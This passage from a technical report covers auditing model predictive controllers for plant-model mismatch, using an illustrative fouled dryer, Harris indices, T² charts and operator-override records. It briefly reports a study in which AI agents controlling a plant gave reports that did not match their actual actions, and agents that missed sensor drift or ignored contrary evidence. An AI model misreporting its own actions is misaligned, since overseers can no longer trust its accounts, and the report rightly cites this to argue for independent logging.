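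At 105 minutes each, 16 steps take 28 hours. Doubling the step size to 20 °C would cut the number needed to four, because it falls with the square of the step size. Stepping between 170 and 190 °C would keep a clean dryer's product between 12% and 8% moisture, which is no further from the 10% target than a step from 180 to 190 °C would take it. The larger steps would be acceptable if the plant can sell or reprocess product at 12% moisture.

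Step tests generally disturb the process, and operators have to watch it while the test runs. Forbes and colleagues note that the experiments that give the best data are also likely to push a plant past its operating limits. Staff at some plants accept small, short deviations in production or quality because they expect a better model to be worth it.

The safeguards in *Narrow and Deep* would suit a step test too. Every command passed through a safety layer that limited the size of each change and the cumulative change. The layer rejected 25 of the 61 commands that reached it, nine of them for exceeding the cumulative limit. At the end of each run, the system restored the original settings and read them back to check. The agents' reports did not always match what they had done, so it is better to take the record of a test from the control system than from whoever ran it.

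### Re-identifying the model from routine data

Some researchers try to make step tests less disruptive by finding the inputs whose effects the model predicts badly, so that engineers need to test only those. Others design test signals that give enough accuracy at the lowest cost. Kono and Koizumi (2023), in *Model Life Extension for Continuous Process*, propose doing without test signals where possible. A continuous plant may keep its setpoints constant for months, then change one when the production plan changes. The plant's response to that change contains some of the information that a step test would provide, without further disrupting production. Engineers can use this response to re-identify the model (estimate its parameters again).

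The method mainly assumes that setpoints change from time to time in normal operation, that the plant ages much more slowly than its setpoints change, and that someone has recorded the inputs and outputs around those changes. In the paper's formulation, the plant settles within dozens of hours, its setpoints change every few months, and it ages over several years. The paper also assumes that the plant is stable and responds approximately linearly. The method doesn't need the MPC algorithm, which is useful because vendors often keep it secret.

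The method starts from the old model and estimates a correction to each of its coefficients. In the paper's test, the model predicts the next value of two outputs from the previous 150 samples of two inputs and two outputs, so it has 1,200 coefficients. Two setpoint changes contain too little information to estimate all of them freely. The method therefore chooses the corrections that minimize

½ × (mean squared prediction error) + *λ* × (sum of the absolute sizes of the corrections)

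The second term penalizes corrections, so most coefficients stay at or near their old values unless changing them improves the predictions enough. *λ* sets the strength of this penalty. To choose it, Kono and Koizumi fit the model to data from around one setpoint change, test it on data from around another, then swap the two. They keep the *λ* with the smallest total error.

They tested this on a simulated pilot-scale distillation column. Its controller adjusts the steam flow and the reflux (condensed liquid that returns to the column) to control the concentrations of the top and bottom products. The controller kept its original model while the researchers changed the simulated column in two ways:

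- They halved both of the gains for reflux, from 12.8 to 6.4 and from 6.6 to 3.3. After correction, the model's gains were within about 0.09 and 0.05 of the true values.
- They increased the dead time between steam and both products from 3 to 7 minutes. The corrected model gave 7.6 minutes.

Without the penalty, the re-identified models showed oscillations that the column did not have. Even with the penalty, the correction added a slight gain error to a part of the model that had been correct.

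These are good results for a simulation, but the simulated changes were large. Kono and Koizumi deliberately made them larger than published thresholds for unacceptable MPC performance, whereas the dryer's fouling reduces its gain by only 5%. The penalty tends to suppress small corrections, so it is unclear whether the method would detect a change of that size. The column's feed flow was constant, and the only random disturbance was measurement noise. In a real plant, the feed might change in the same week as the setpoint, and the method could attribute its effect to ageing.

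Suppose the plant in the illustration lowers its moisture target from 10% to 9% and updates the model's target to match. The model then raises the temperature by 5 °C, which should lower the product moisture by 1.0 points but lowers it by only 0.95 in the fouled dryer. With one averaged reading before and one after each change, the plant would need about 63 such changes to detect this shortfall with 80% power. The method in the paper uses the whole course of each response, so it should need fewer changes, but it can update the model only as often as setpoints change. According to the paper, this is often enough because engineers usually tune MPC controllers to tolerate some mismatch.

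Re-identification can also build a sensor error into the model, as happened with the adaptive dryer model.

### Why a sensor needs an independent reference

A reference is independent if the fault the auditor is looking for cannot affect it. To check the dryer's feed sensor, the laboratory can weigh a sample of feed, dry it completely in an oven and weigh it again. If 100 g of feed becomes 70 g, the feed contained 30% moisture, whatever the sensor or the control model shows. The laboratory's scales and oven also need checks, but dust on the feed sensor does not affect them.

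The control model cannot serve as this reference, because it calculates its recommendation from the same feed reading. A second sensor of the same type beside the first is better, but both may collect the same dust and drift together. Product quality is also a poor reference. Suppose staff at the fouled dryer see wet product, blame the feed sensor and adjust it until the product returns to 10%. The dryer will still be fouled, and the sensor will now show about 31.1% for feed at 30%, so the model will recommend 185.3 °C.

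One known sample can reveal a sensor error, but the auditor needs at least two to tell a fixed offset from a proportional error. If a moisture sensor reads 29% for a 30% sample, it might be reading 1 percentage point low at every level or 3.3% low in proportion. For a 20% sample, the first fault would give 19.0% and the second 19.3%. The auditor should test the samples with the sensor where it is installed, because a test on a clean bench can miss the effects of dust or a loose mounting. The samples need sealed containers, since a few hours in a warm plant could change their moisture.

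Independent moisture measurements can be hard to get in timber drying. RISE explains that Swedish kilns rarely use online moisture probes because staff would have to attach and remove them for every batch. Timber also moves through a continuous kiln, so moisture there has to be measured without contact. The thermal camera measures the surface temperature of the wood and of reference surfaces, and a model based on laboratory data for spruce converts the temperatures to moisture. A camera like this could help reveal a drifting probe because the two work differently. But its moisture figures are estimates that someone would still have to check against samples of the wood in that kiln.

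### The simulated kiln with a failing sensor

RISE has also tested whether AI agents notice sensor drift. According to Elektroniktidningen, a Swedish electronics magazine, the agents had to monitor a timber kiln in a simulated sawmill, diagnose faults and request actions within set limits. A moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, and none of the AI models identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged, and no alarm went off.

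The magazine does not name the models or give the number of runs, the rate of drift or the other readings available to the agents. The experiment is part of OTTO, a three-year project on connecting industrial control systems to modern IT. RISE coordinates the project, which began in April 2026. *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* (2026), the summary by the funding agency Vinnova, does not mention the kiln test, and RISE does not appear to have published a fuller account. The result is therefore a warning about this kind of fault, but it gives auditors no failure rate to apply to other systems.

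The most important factor is what other data the agents had. If the faulty sensor was their only source of moisture data, a slow drift could look just like a real change in the wood, and a human expert might have missed it too. Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, says that an agent is only as good as what its tools let it see. RISE is working on adding descriptions to industrial data, such as what a sensor measures, its location, its unit and its plausible values. These could help an agent notice an impossible reading, but a sensor that drifts by a point or two may stay within the plausible range for weeks.

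Another possibility is that the agents had enough evidence but did not use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced errors through the records of language-model agents doing other kinds of tasks. In 68 runs (72% of those studied), the record contained evidence against the agent's mistaken belief or action before the failure became visible. The agents acted on it in only seven of those runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19.

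Repeating the kiln test with an occasional oven-dried sample among the agents' readings would help distinguish these explanations. If the agents then found the drift, they had probably missed it before because they lacked an independent reference. If they still missed it, giving a similar agent more sensors in a real kiln would probably not be enough, and the plant would need a fixed rule that raises an alarm whenever the sensor and sample readings differ by more than a set amount.

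## What routine operating data show, and what feedback hides

Physical tests use staff time and sometimes product. The plant's control system stores temperatures, moisture readings and recommended settings every minute, and an auditor can analyse these records without disturbing the dryer. But the records come from a plant where feedback has already corrected many of the errors the auditor is looking for.

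In the illustration so far, an operator has corrected for the fouled dryer by hand, but many controllers do this automatically. Pannocchia, Bottai and De Luca write in *MPC Performance Monitoring of a Rigorously Simulated Industrial Process* that all industrial MPC algorithms have some way of removing a lasting gap between the result and its target. A common way is a running correction that the controller adds to its later predictions. This report calls it the correction term (or automatic bias), and a replay has to reset it.

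Suppose the dryer's control model has such a term and updates it each time the dryer settles. The feed stays at 30% moisture. The dryer is fouled, so its actual *g* is 0.19, while the model uses 0.20.

| Round (illustration) | Correction term | Air temperature | Product moisture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 180.0 °C | 11.0% |
| 2 | 1.00 points | 185.0 °C | 10.05% |
| 3 | 1.05 points | 185.25 °C | 10.00% |
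| Settled | 1.05 points | 185.3 °C | 10.00% |

After round 1 the product is 1 point wetter than the model predicted, so the model adds 1 point to its next prediction and specifies a temperature 5 °C higher. By round 3 the product is back on target. The shift log is empty because nobody has changed a setting, but the model still contains the wrong *g*.

### The Harris index

The Harris index compares the variability of a control loop with the lowest variability that feedback could achieve, which depends on the loop's dead time. If the dryer has a dead time of 5 minutes, no feedback controller can prevent the first 5 minutes of wetter product after a disturbance.

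Harris and Seppala, in *Recent Developments in Controller Performance Monitoring and Assessment Techniques*, give the lowest achievable variance as

*V*ₘᵢₙ = (1 + *ψ*₁² + *ψ*₂² + … + *ψ*ₘ²) × *σ*²

Here *σ*² is the variance of the random shocks that disturb the process, *ψ*₁ is the fraction of a shock still present in the result one sampling period later, and *m* is the last period before an action can take effect. The index is then

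*η* = *V*ₘᵢₙ / *V*

where *V* is the variance the loop actually has. A value of 1 means that no linear feedback controller could do better with the same actuator and sampling period, and a value near 0 means that there is a lot of room for improvement. Harris and Seppala subtract this ratio from 1, which makes 0 the best score, so an auditor should check which version the plant's software reports.

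The index is popular because it needs no plant model or test signal. The feedback controller does not affect the shocks or the values of *ψ* up to *m*, so routine data are enough to estimate them if the dead time is known. *Controller Performance Assessment in Set Point Tracking and Regulatory Control* (Thornhill, Huang and Shah, 2003) fits a time-series model to the recorded control errors (target minus measurement) to predict each error one dead time ahead. The index is the variance of the prediction errors divided by the variance of the control errors.

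Suppose the clean dryer's moisture has a variance of 0.04 and the unpredictable part is 0.03, so the index is 0.75. Fouling makes each temperature change about 5% less effective, which would hardly alter the index once the correction term has brought the product back to 10%. The index could also stay near 0.75 in an uncorrected dryer with the product at 11%, because variance measures only scatter around the average. Harris and Seppala recommend replacing the variance with the mean squared error from the target. For the uncorrected dryer, the index then falls to 0.03 / (0.04 + 1²), or about 0.03, which clearly signals a problem. The change doesn't help with the corrected dryer, because its average is on target.

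The score also depends on what the plant was doing at the time. Thornhill and colleagues tested eight controller settings on the level and temperature loops of a pilot-scale tank. The score during a setpoint change was unrelated to the score during steady running with the same settings. The kind of disturbance also matters, because a regular oscillation from a sticking valve is more predictable than random noise. Two scores are therefore comparable only if they come from similar operation.

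A plant may sensibly accept a low score in exchange for a gentler controller, because reaching the minimum variance can require violent movements that wear out valves. A loop with a perfect score can still make product outside its specification, and the process then has to change because retuning will not help. The basic formula also stops applying while an actuator is at its limit, such as the dryer's 200 °C cap.

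### Prediction errors and the correction term

The prediction error is a more direct measure of plant-model mismatch:

*e* = *y* − *ŷ*

where *y* is the measured result and *ŷ* is the prediction. But *ŷ* can mean two different things. Tang (2025), in *Learning the Integral Quadratic Constraints on Plant-Model Mismatch*, subtracts the output of the original model, without any correction. At 185.3 °C the dryer's original model predicts 8.95%, the sensor shows 10.0%, and the residual is 1.05 points. Pannocchia and colleagues subtract a prediction that already includes the correction term. That prediction is 10.0%, so the error is zero. An auditor who exports this second signal from the plant's records will conclude that the model fits perfectly.

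The auditor should therefore chart the correction term. In the fouled dryer it moves from 0 to about 1.05 points and stays there, while the product moisture, the corrected prediction error and the Harris index all look normal. *Data-Driven Dead-Zone Compensation via Projection in Predictive Control Setting* (2026) uses the same idea to estimate a fault that no sensor measures, a dead band in which an actuator fails to respond. At steady state, the gap between the measured output and an uncorrected prediction gives the size of the fault. According to the paper, the method works when one actuator is in its dead band at a time. This condition matters for larger plants, since separating simultaneous faults would take additional independent measurements.

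In the dryer too, several causes can produce the same correction.

| Illustration, feed at 30% | Air temperature | True product moisture | Correction term |
|---|---|---|---|
| As commissioned | 180.0 °C | 10.0% | 0 |
| Fouling, *g* = 0.19 | 185.3 °C | 10.0% | 1.05 points |
| Feed sensor reads 1 point low | 180.0 °C | 10.0% | 1.00 points |
| Product sensor reads 1 point high | 185.0 °C | 9.0% | 1.00 points |
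| Update changes the model's *g* to 0.2105 | 180.0 °C | 10.0% | 1.05 points |
| Plant lowers its target to 9%, model keeps 10% | 180.0 °C | 10.0% | 0 |

When the product sensor is faulty, the control loop's correction does harm. The loop dries the product to 9% moisture to bring the reading to 10%, and every chart that uses this sensor looks normal.

Ordinary changes in the feed can help narrow down the cause. Fouling causes a loss of 0.01 points for every degree above 80 °C, so the correction term grows with heating, from about 0.79 points for feed at 25% to 1.16 points for feed at 32%. A fixed sensor offset gives 1.00 points for both feeds. Plotting the term against temperature would distinguish fouling from a fixed offset, although a proportional sensor error would also produce a slope. The changed *g* in the software gives nearly the same slope as fouling, but fixed-input replay detects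 the software change.

Alarm limits for the chart need care because the correction term usually moves slowly, so each value resembles the one before. Schäfer and Çinar, in *Multivariable MPC Performance Assessment, Monitoring and Diagnosis*, warn that traditional control charts can give wrong results on such data. They instead fit a time-series model to the performance measure they monitor and chart that model's errors. This suits sudden faults, but it could miss fouling that develops over months, because the time-series model would follow most of the drift. For slow changes, charting daily averages is simpler, with limits based on how much those averages varied during a good period.

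### When a prediction error matters

Pannocchia and colleagues look for patterns in the corrected prediction error. If the model and its correction mechanism are right, each error should be unrelated to the earlier ones, a property known as whiteness. If the errors have a pattern, they check whether the controller's actions help explain it. If the actions do, the model is wrong. Otherwise the model is right and the fault is in the part of the software that updates the correction.

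One test of this method used a detailed simulation of a crude oil distillation unit with 14 adjustable settings and 25 controlled variables. The controller's model came from an operating point that the plant had since left. The paper describes this situation as frequent, because model predictive control itself tends to move a plant to a more profitable point. The method's whiteness ratio should be below 1 for a good model. It was between 1,087 and 3,641 for the four product qualities, so the method correctly identified the model as wrong.

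Recalculating only how the controller updates its estimates reduced the control cost by 36%, and identifying a new model as well reduced it by 80%. Even with the new model, the four whiteness ratios were between about 580 and 1,020, which the researchers attribute to the unavoidable gap between a linear model and a nonlinear plant. For naphtha and kerosene, the ratio was lower after recalculating the updates alone than with the new model, although the new model controlled the plant far better. The whiteness ratio seems good at detecting mismatch, but a real plant would probably always fail the test, and the size of the ratio is a poor guide to how much the mismatch matters.

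Controllers can absorb a lot of model mismatch before performance suffers. Schäfer and Çinar simulated MPC of an evaporator and monitored the control cost in a known good period divided by the current cost. They had to halve every entry in the matrix relating the evaporator's inputs to its behaviour before performance fell by much. They also monitored a ratio comparing the model's predicted performance with the plant's actual performance. It fell when mismatch increased, but also when sensor noise or unmeasured disturbances grew, so it could not identify the cause by itself.

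*A Hierarchical Approach to Monitoring Control Performance and Plant-Model Mismatch* (Sheriff, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same masking in a simulated tablet press. Short-term indicators, such as the accumulated control error, could identify severe mismatch but could not clearly separate mild mismatch from none, because the controller handled the mild case well. The statistical dependence between the model's errors and the controller's actions did separate them, flagging five input–output pairs under mild mismatch and seven under severe mismatch. However, the researchers injected a random test signal to get this result, so it does not show that undisturbed operating data would have been enough.

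Plants use feedback because this absorption protects the product. It stops when the controller reaches the 200 °C cap. At that temperature, a clean dryer can bring feed at 34% moisture down to 10%, but the fouled dryer can do this only for feed with up to 32.8% moisture. If a delivery arrives at 34%, the fouled dryer's product will come out at 11.2%, and the failure will look sudden even though it has been developing for months. During those months, the plant also pays for hotter air.

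### Comparing performance with a good period

Single charts can miss a combination of values that is unusual only when taken together. The Mahalanobis distance *T*² (no relation to the temperature *T*) measures how far a whole set of performance figures, or features, lies from a baseline period, a stretch of operation that engineers judged acceptable:

*T*² = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*)

Here *z* is the list of current features, *μ* their averages in the baseline period, and *Σ* their covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varied and which ones rose and fell together.

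Suppose the dryer's baseline has an average feed moisture of 30% with a standard deviation of 1 point. The temperature follows the feed at 5 °C per point, with a further scatter of 1 °C. The temperature's overall standard deviation is then about 5.1 °C, so the fouled dryer's 185.3 °C is only about one standard deviation above average and would pass on its own chart. But the feed is at 30%, for which the baseline leads one to expect 180 °C. For these two features the formula reduces to

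*T*² = (0 / 1)² + (5.3 / 1)² ≈ 28

against a 95% limit of 5.99. A window with feed at 31% and air at 185 °C gives a *T*² of only 1, because in the baseline that temperature was normal for that feed.

*T*² detects the masked fouling here only because the features include feed moisture and air temperature. If the auditor had instead chosen the average and variance of product moisture, the fouled dryer would have passed. A feed sensor that reads 1 point low would also trigger the alarm, with a *T*² of 26, so the alarm does not identify the cause. *T*² also rises when performance improves, for example when energy use falls well below its baseline. If the dryer was already fouled during the baseline period, the baseline will include fouling as part of normal operation.

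*Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of monitoring on a detailed simulation of a district heating network. Every five minutes, a model predictive controller set the temperature of the water leaving the heating station, planning six hours ahead to supply five consumers at low cost. Its prediction model was a neural network.

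The researchers calculated eight features over 12-hour windows. These were the average and the variance of four quantities:

- the power generated relative to the consumers' demand;
- the cost of generating it;
- the extent to which flows and temperatures broke their limits;
- the total demand.

The performance features include demand because the acceptable values of the others depend on it. They were chosen over prediction accuracy alone because predictions can get worse without harming control.

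The baseline was 35 simulated days of acceptable operation, with demand scaled by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4 each day. The limit for *T*² was 15.51. If the eight features were normally distributed, *T*² would stay below this limit 95% of the time. They were not strictly normal, and the researchers call the limit an informed heuristic. They then simulated three changes, each starting after three days, and required three days of persistent breaches before the system responded.

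| Change in the simulation | First response: tuning | Second response: new model |
|---|---|---|
| Water leaves the station 1 °C cooler than the controller requested | Brought *T*² back below the limit | Not needed |
| Demand moves to a range missing from the model's training data, so predictions are slightly wrong | Brought *T*² back below the limit | Not needed |
| Demand moves further, so predictions are badly wrong | Failed | Restored acceptable performance |

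The tuning used reinforcement learning to adjust extra penalties and safety margins in the controller, and did not change the neural network. In the first two cases, *T*² was consistently below the limit again after eight days. The controller had become more conservative and allowed smaller temperature swings, which slightly reduced efficiency in one case.

These results support using *T*² to decide when to act, but its return to normal in two cases does not mean the faults were gone. *T*² fell because performance recovered, even though in the first case the water still left the station 1 °C cooler than requested, and in the second the prediction model was as inaccurate as before. The auditor should therefore read the chart together with a log of every retuning. The high readings after the changes in demand are also hard to interpret, because demand is one of the features and an unusual level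 can raise *T*² even if the controller still performs well. The study reports only three simulated changes, too few to give a reliable rate of missed faults or false alarms.

### How often a 95% limit gives a false alarm

In a plant where nothing has changed, a 95% limit produces a false breach in one window out of 20. With two independent 12-hour windows a day, that is about one every ten days. An auditor who investigated each one would soon stop taking the alarm seriously.

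The true rate of false breaches may be higher than 5%, because 35 days contain only 70 separate 12-hour windows from which to estimate eight averages and 36 variances and covariances. If the features were normally distributed and the windows independent, uncertainty in those estimates would raise the rate at a limit of 15.51 to about 11%, or one false breach every four or five days. A limit of about 19 would bring it back to 5%.

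Requiring a breach to persist for three days, or six windows, prevents most false alarms. Six independent false breaches in a row would practically never happen, but real windows are not fully independent because a week of unusual weather affects all the windows in it.

A persistence rule also delays the response and can miss moderate faults. If a fault pushes 80% of windows over the limit, the chance that any given six all breach is 26%. Requiring at least five breaches in six raises this to 66% and still keeps false alarms very rare. A delay of several days does little harm when fouling builds up over months, but a broken sensor needs a separate, faster alarm.

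### Why steady data say little about the gain

A year of stored data can't replace the step test for estimating *g* if the dryer has run steadily at one operating point. Suppose it stayed at 185.3 °C with feed at 30% and product at 10%. The records would fit a *g* of 0.19 with correct sensors, a *g* of 0.20 with a feed sensor that reads 1.05 points low, or a *g* of 0.21 with one that reads 2.1 points low. More data from the same point can't show which is correct.

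Small variations in temperature during normal operation give the auditor a little information. The 16 step tests described earlier would give 32 readings, half of them 10 °C hotter than the rest, for a standard deviation of 5 °C. If the standard deviation in normal operation is only 0.5 °C, the auditor needs 100 times as many readings for the same precision, which would take nearly eight months at one settled reading every 105 minutes.

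Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that the temperature moves independently of everything else that affects the product, whereas under feedback it responds to the product. Suppose the feed moisture to a clean dryer rises from 30% to 31% without the sensor detecting it, and the controller has so far raised the air temperature from 180 to 182.5 °C. Product moisture is now 10.5%, up from 10%. The records show a 2.5 °C rise in air temperature alongside a 0.5-point rise in product moisture, so heating appears to add 0.20 points of moisture per degree when it actually removes 0.20.

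*Data Quality Over Quantity* (2022), a guide to analysing process data, gives a similar example from distillation. Closed-loop records showed a negative correlation between reflux and the purity of the top product. More reflux raises purity, but the controller and the operators added reflux whenever purity was low.

The problem can also be written as an equation. Let *y* be the product's deviation from target, *u* the change in temperature, and suppose

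*y* (next) = *a* *y* + *b* *u* + noise

If the controller always raises the temperature by 2 °C for each point of excess moisture, then *u* = 2*y*, and the equation becomes

*y* (next) = (*a* + 2*b*) *y* + noise

The data determine only the sum *a* + 2*b*. This sum is 0.72 both when *a* = 0.80 and *b* = −0.04, where heating dries the product, and when *a* = 0.70 and *b* = +0.01, where heating makes it wetter. Engee's *Closed-loop identification*, a page of software documentation, uses a simple case of this kind to show that an independent outside signal removes the ambiguity. More complicated controllers and known time delays can also remove some of it, but the estimates may still be poor.

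Updating a model without accounting for this bias can be worse than keeping the old one. *On a closed-loop identification challenge in feedback optimization* (2025) analyses software that uses a plant model to search for the best steady setpoints. If the model comes from closed-loop data, its bias can, in an extreme case, make each round of the search move away from the optimum. Whether this happens depends on how strongly the original loop suppressed disturbances and on the ratio of noise to useful signal.

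Auditors can still find useful stretches in old records. Besides the setpoint changes that Kono and Koizumi rely on, start-ups and large swings in measured feed moisture move the plant in ways that the product reading did not cause. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (2017) warns against fitting a model to one very long record, because the uninformative parts outweigh the informative ones. The paper instead combines separate segments, and in its gas turbine example no single archived data set was informative enough. The segments need to come from the same plant condition, because data from a different operating regime may no longer be relevant (*The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control*, 2025). For the dryer, start-ups from before and after the fouling should not go into the same estimate of *g*.

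### Alarms on changes in the inputs

Many monitoring tools for machine learning raise an alarm when the distribution of a model's inputs changes. In *A monitoring framework for deployed machine learning models with supply chain examples*, Eck, Kabakci-Zorlu and colleagues (2022) tested whether such alarms give early warning of worse predictions. They monitored three models that forecast retail sales, comparing each day's inputs and forecasts with those from training. They calculated the forecast errors a week later, when the actual sales were available.

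Every test for a change in distribution was highly significant, yet the forecast errors stayed stable for all three models. The tests were significant mainly because the samples were so large. The researchers used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and runs from 0 to 1. With 332,000 values in each sample, a distance of 0.0033 is significant at the 5% level, and with 13.5 million the threshold falls to 0.0005. In one example the distribution of forecasts had shifted by a distance of 0.065, but the researchers judged that this made no operational difference.

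The study covers each model for at most a few weeks of March 2022, soon after training, and no model got worse in that time. It therefore cannot show whether input alarms would have come before a real loss of accuracy, though it does show that statistical significance alone is a bad trigger for an alarm.

Process data pose the same risk, because sensors produce so many readings. If the dryer records feed moisture every minute, a month contains about 43,000 values. If those values were independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point, a difference of 0.013 points between two months' averages would be statistically significant, but it would change the recommended temperature by less than 0.1 °C. Consecutive readings are not independent, so a test that assumes they are will produce even more false alarms.

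A better input alarm uses a threshold based on the process, such as the moisture of the wettest feed in the data used to build the model. It would warn plant staff that the model is extrapolating, but it would not detect the fouled dryer, where the feed is the same as at commissioning.

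## What records of operator action show

When an operator adds 5.3 °C to the temperature that the fouled dryer's model recommends, the size of the correction indicates how wrong the model is. An auditor can use this evidence only if the plant has stored it, and that depends largely on how the operator made the correction.

### Seven ways to correct the dryer

In the illustration, the fouled dryer needs 185.3 °C for feed at 30% moisture, but the model recommends 180 °C. An operator can bring the product back to 10% moisture in at least seven ways. The gap in the table is the applied temperature minus the recommended one.

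| Form of compensation | What the operator does | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Manual mode | Switches the dryer to manual and enters 185.3 °C | +5.3 °C |
| Rejected advice | Keeps the dryer at 185.3 °C although an advisory display recommends 180 °C | +5.3 °C |
| Standing bias | Enters a correction of +5.3 °C once and leaves it in force | +5.3 °C |
| Narrowed limit | Raises the lowest permitted air temperature to 185.3 °C | +5.3 °C |
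| Changed setpoint | Lowers the model's moisture target from 10% to 8.95% | 0 |
| Edited input | Types in a feed moisture of 31.05% in place of the sensor's 30% | 0 |
| Altered upstream setting | Feeds the dryer 5% more slowly | 0 |

The last row assumes that *g* rises in proportion as the feed slows, which takes it from 0.19 back to 0.20.

Ordinary logs can miss most of these. Control Station's *When Operators Become the Controller* (2026), a software vendor's guide to simple control loops, counts an intervention when an operator switches modes, changes a setpoint in automatic or changes an output in manual. That count would include the switch to manual and the lower moisture target, but not the standing bias, the narrowed limit or the edited input, unless the plant's software logs them as setpoint changes. Rejected advice produces no event because the operator did nothing. The slower feed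 would appear in the log of a different controller, where it looks like an ordinary production decision.

Even a controller's mode can be misleading. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) points out that an upper controller can remain in automatic while the controller below it is not in the required mode. In the dryer, the control model could show "automatic" all day while the burner's temperature controller ran in manual.

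A narrowed limit is a cruder correction than a bias. If the feed drops to 25% moisture, the model recommends 155 °C, but the new minimum holds the air at 185.3 °C and the product comes out at 5% moisture. With a standing bias, the air would be at 160.3 °C and the product at 9.7%.

In a controller with many variables, a narrowed limit can also change settings that the operator never touched. Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues give a small example in *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, where the software chooses the most profitable combination of two settings. Tightening the limit on one measured result changes which combination is best, and one of the settings then has to move in the opposite direction. In a real plant this could mean less feed or more steam. The controller on one unit of the Burnaby refinery in Canada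 has 64 controlled variables, so tracing such a move back to one changed limit can take an engineer a long time.

### What to record for each correction

An event record needs eight fields. The example is the standing bias from the illustration.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March, 09:20 |
| Plant state | Feed sensor 30%, last product sample 11.0%, target 10%, normal feed rate, limits 120–200 °C |
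| Recommended action | 180 °C |
| Applied action | 185.3 °C |
| Who or what changed it | Shift operator, by standing bias |
| Reason | Wet sample, operator suspects deposits |
| Later result | 10.0% at 11:30 |
| Removal | 2 June, 15:00, after cleaning |

The plant state should include both the sensor readings as they arrived and the values the model received, so that an auditor can find edited inputs by comparing the two. It should also include the target, limits and feed rate, since operators can use all three to compensate.

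To record the applied action, the plant should read the value back from the equipment. In *Narrow and Deep*, the software checks whether a person has recently written to the plant before it writes each setpoint. It then reads the setpoint back and records the command, whether accepted or refused. *Mind the Execution Gap* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar "execution receipt" for simulated robots. The robot's actuator sends a record of which action it carried out with the next measurement, so the controller does not have to assume that its latest command arrived in time.

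It matters who or what caused a gap, because people are not the only cause. For feed at 36%, the software's 200 °C cap limits the temperature and produces a gap of −10 °C without any operator action.

An advisory system also needs to record how the operator responded to the advice. In its air-traffic example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists six responses that could serve as categories: accepting a recommendation, overriding it, modifying it, asking someone else to verify it, temporarily disabling the function, and escalating the problem. Without such a record, an unchanged dryer setting could mean that the operator rejected the advice or never saw it.

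Plant records are probably most likely to omit why an operator added a bias and when it was removed. Balaji, Weibel and Agarwal (2016), in *Managing Commercial HVAC Systems*, interviewed ten people who worked with the heating and cooling controls of large buildings. Operators often overrode a setting for a repair and forgot to release it, and one interviewee described overrides that stay in place "for weeks or years". The software kept a limited number of past operator actions and had no field for a note. At one university it stored sensor data for only three days. The study is small, ten years old and about buildings, but a forgotten bias would do similar harm in the dryer. After cleaning, *g* returns to 0.20, and if the bias is still in force, the product comes out at 8.95%.

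### Which temperature to compare with the result

The model recommends 180 °C and predicts 10% moisture at that temperature, but the dryer ran at 185.3 °C. The laboratory also measures 10%, so comparing the two moisture figures shows no error. At 185.3 °C the model predicts 8.95%, which leaves a residual of 1.05 points, the same as when the automatic correction term raised the temperature. This residual measures the model's error at the applied temperature. The auditor has to estimate separately what the product's moisture would have been at 180 °C.

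The residual should be calculated from the sensor's feed reading. If the operator has typed in 31.05% and the auditor uses that figure, the model predicts 10.0% and the residual disappears. With the slower feed, the residual is zero even when calculated correctly, because the dryer again removes 0.20 points per degree. The only trace is then the 5% of production lost.

Retraining poses the same choice. Suppose engineers re-estimate *g* from the fouled dryer's records:

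- With the recommended temperature, *g* = (30 − 10) / (180 − 80) = 0.20.
- With the applied temperature, *g* = (30 − 10) / (185.3 − 80) = 0.19.

The first calculation returns the old value because the old value produced the recommended temperatures, and more data doesn't correct this. For feed at 25%, the model recommends 155 °C, and the operator raises it to 158.9 °C to get 10%. Calculating from the recommended temperature again gives 15 / 75 = 0.20. The retrained model fits every record perfectly, so the engineers may conclude that nothing has changed. If the operator corrects only part of the error, the estimate falls between the old and current values. For example, adding 3 °C for feed at 30% leaves the product at 10.43% and gives an estimate of 0.196.

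Reinforcement learning has a version of this problem when a safety filter changes an action before the equipment carries it out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training the critic, which estimates how good an action is, on the executed action, because otherwise the critic credits results to actions that never took place. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a short proof that records containing the executed action describe the filtered system, while records containing the proposed action are generally inconsistent with it.

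Wen and colleagues tested the effect of the wrong pairing in simulation, using delays and lost messages to make the applied action differ from the command. One of their controllers, DreamerV3, keeps a running estimate of its situation and updates it using the previous action. Giving it the applied action improved both its predictions and its control if it had been trained on applied actions, but did not consistently help versions trained on commands. A plant with this kind of model may therefore need to retrain it on applied actions before switching the signal, whereas the dryer's formula needs no retraining.

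No people took part in those simulations. Retraining on the temperature actually applied removes one error but leaves two other problems. An operator changes the temperature in response to the product, so the data still have the feedback bias that affects all closed-loop records. A faulty feed sensor can also produce the same 0.19.

### Override counts, time in manual and signed bias

Suppose the dryer's model issues one recommendation per eight-hour shift, or 90 a month. For the first two months, operators who see a wet sample switch to manual for the rest of the shift and add 5 °C. At the start of the third month, one operator enters a standing bias. At the start of the fourth, another replaces the bias with a higher minimum temperature. The signed bias in the table is the average gap over the whole month, with its plus or minus sign.

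| Month (illustration) | Actual *g* | Overrides | Time in manual | Signed bias | Time at a narrowed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 18 | 20% | +1.0 °C | 0% |
| 2 | 0.195 | 46 | 51% | +2.6 °C | 0% |
| 3 | 0.190 | 1 | 0% | +5.3 °C | 0% |
| 4 | 0.190 | 1 | 0% | +5.3 °C | 100% |

Overrides fall from 46 to 1 just as the fouling reaches its worst, but the signed bias shows that operators have not come to trust the model. A manager who sees only the first two measures could reasonably conclude that they have. The signed bias must be calculated from the applied and recommended temperatures, because the bias stored in the software drops to zero in month 4.

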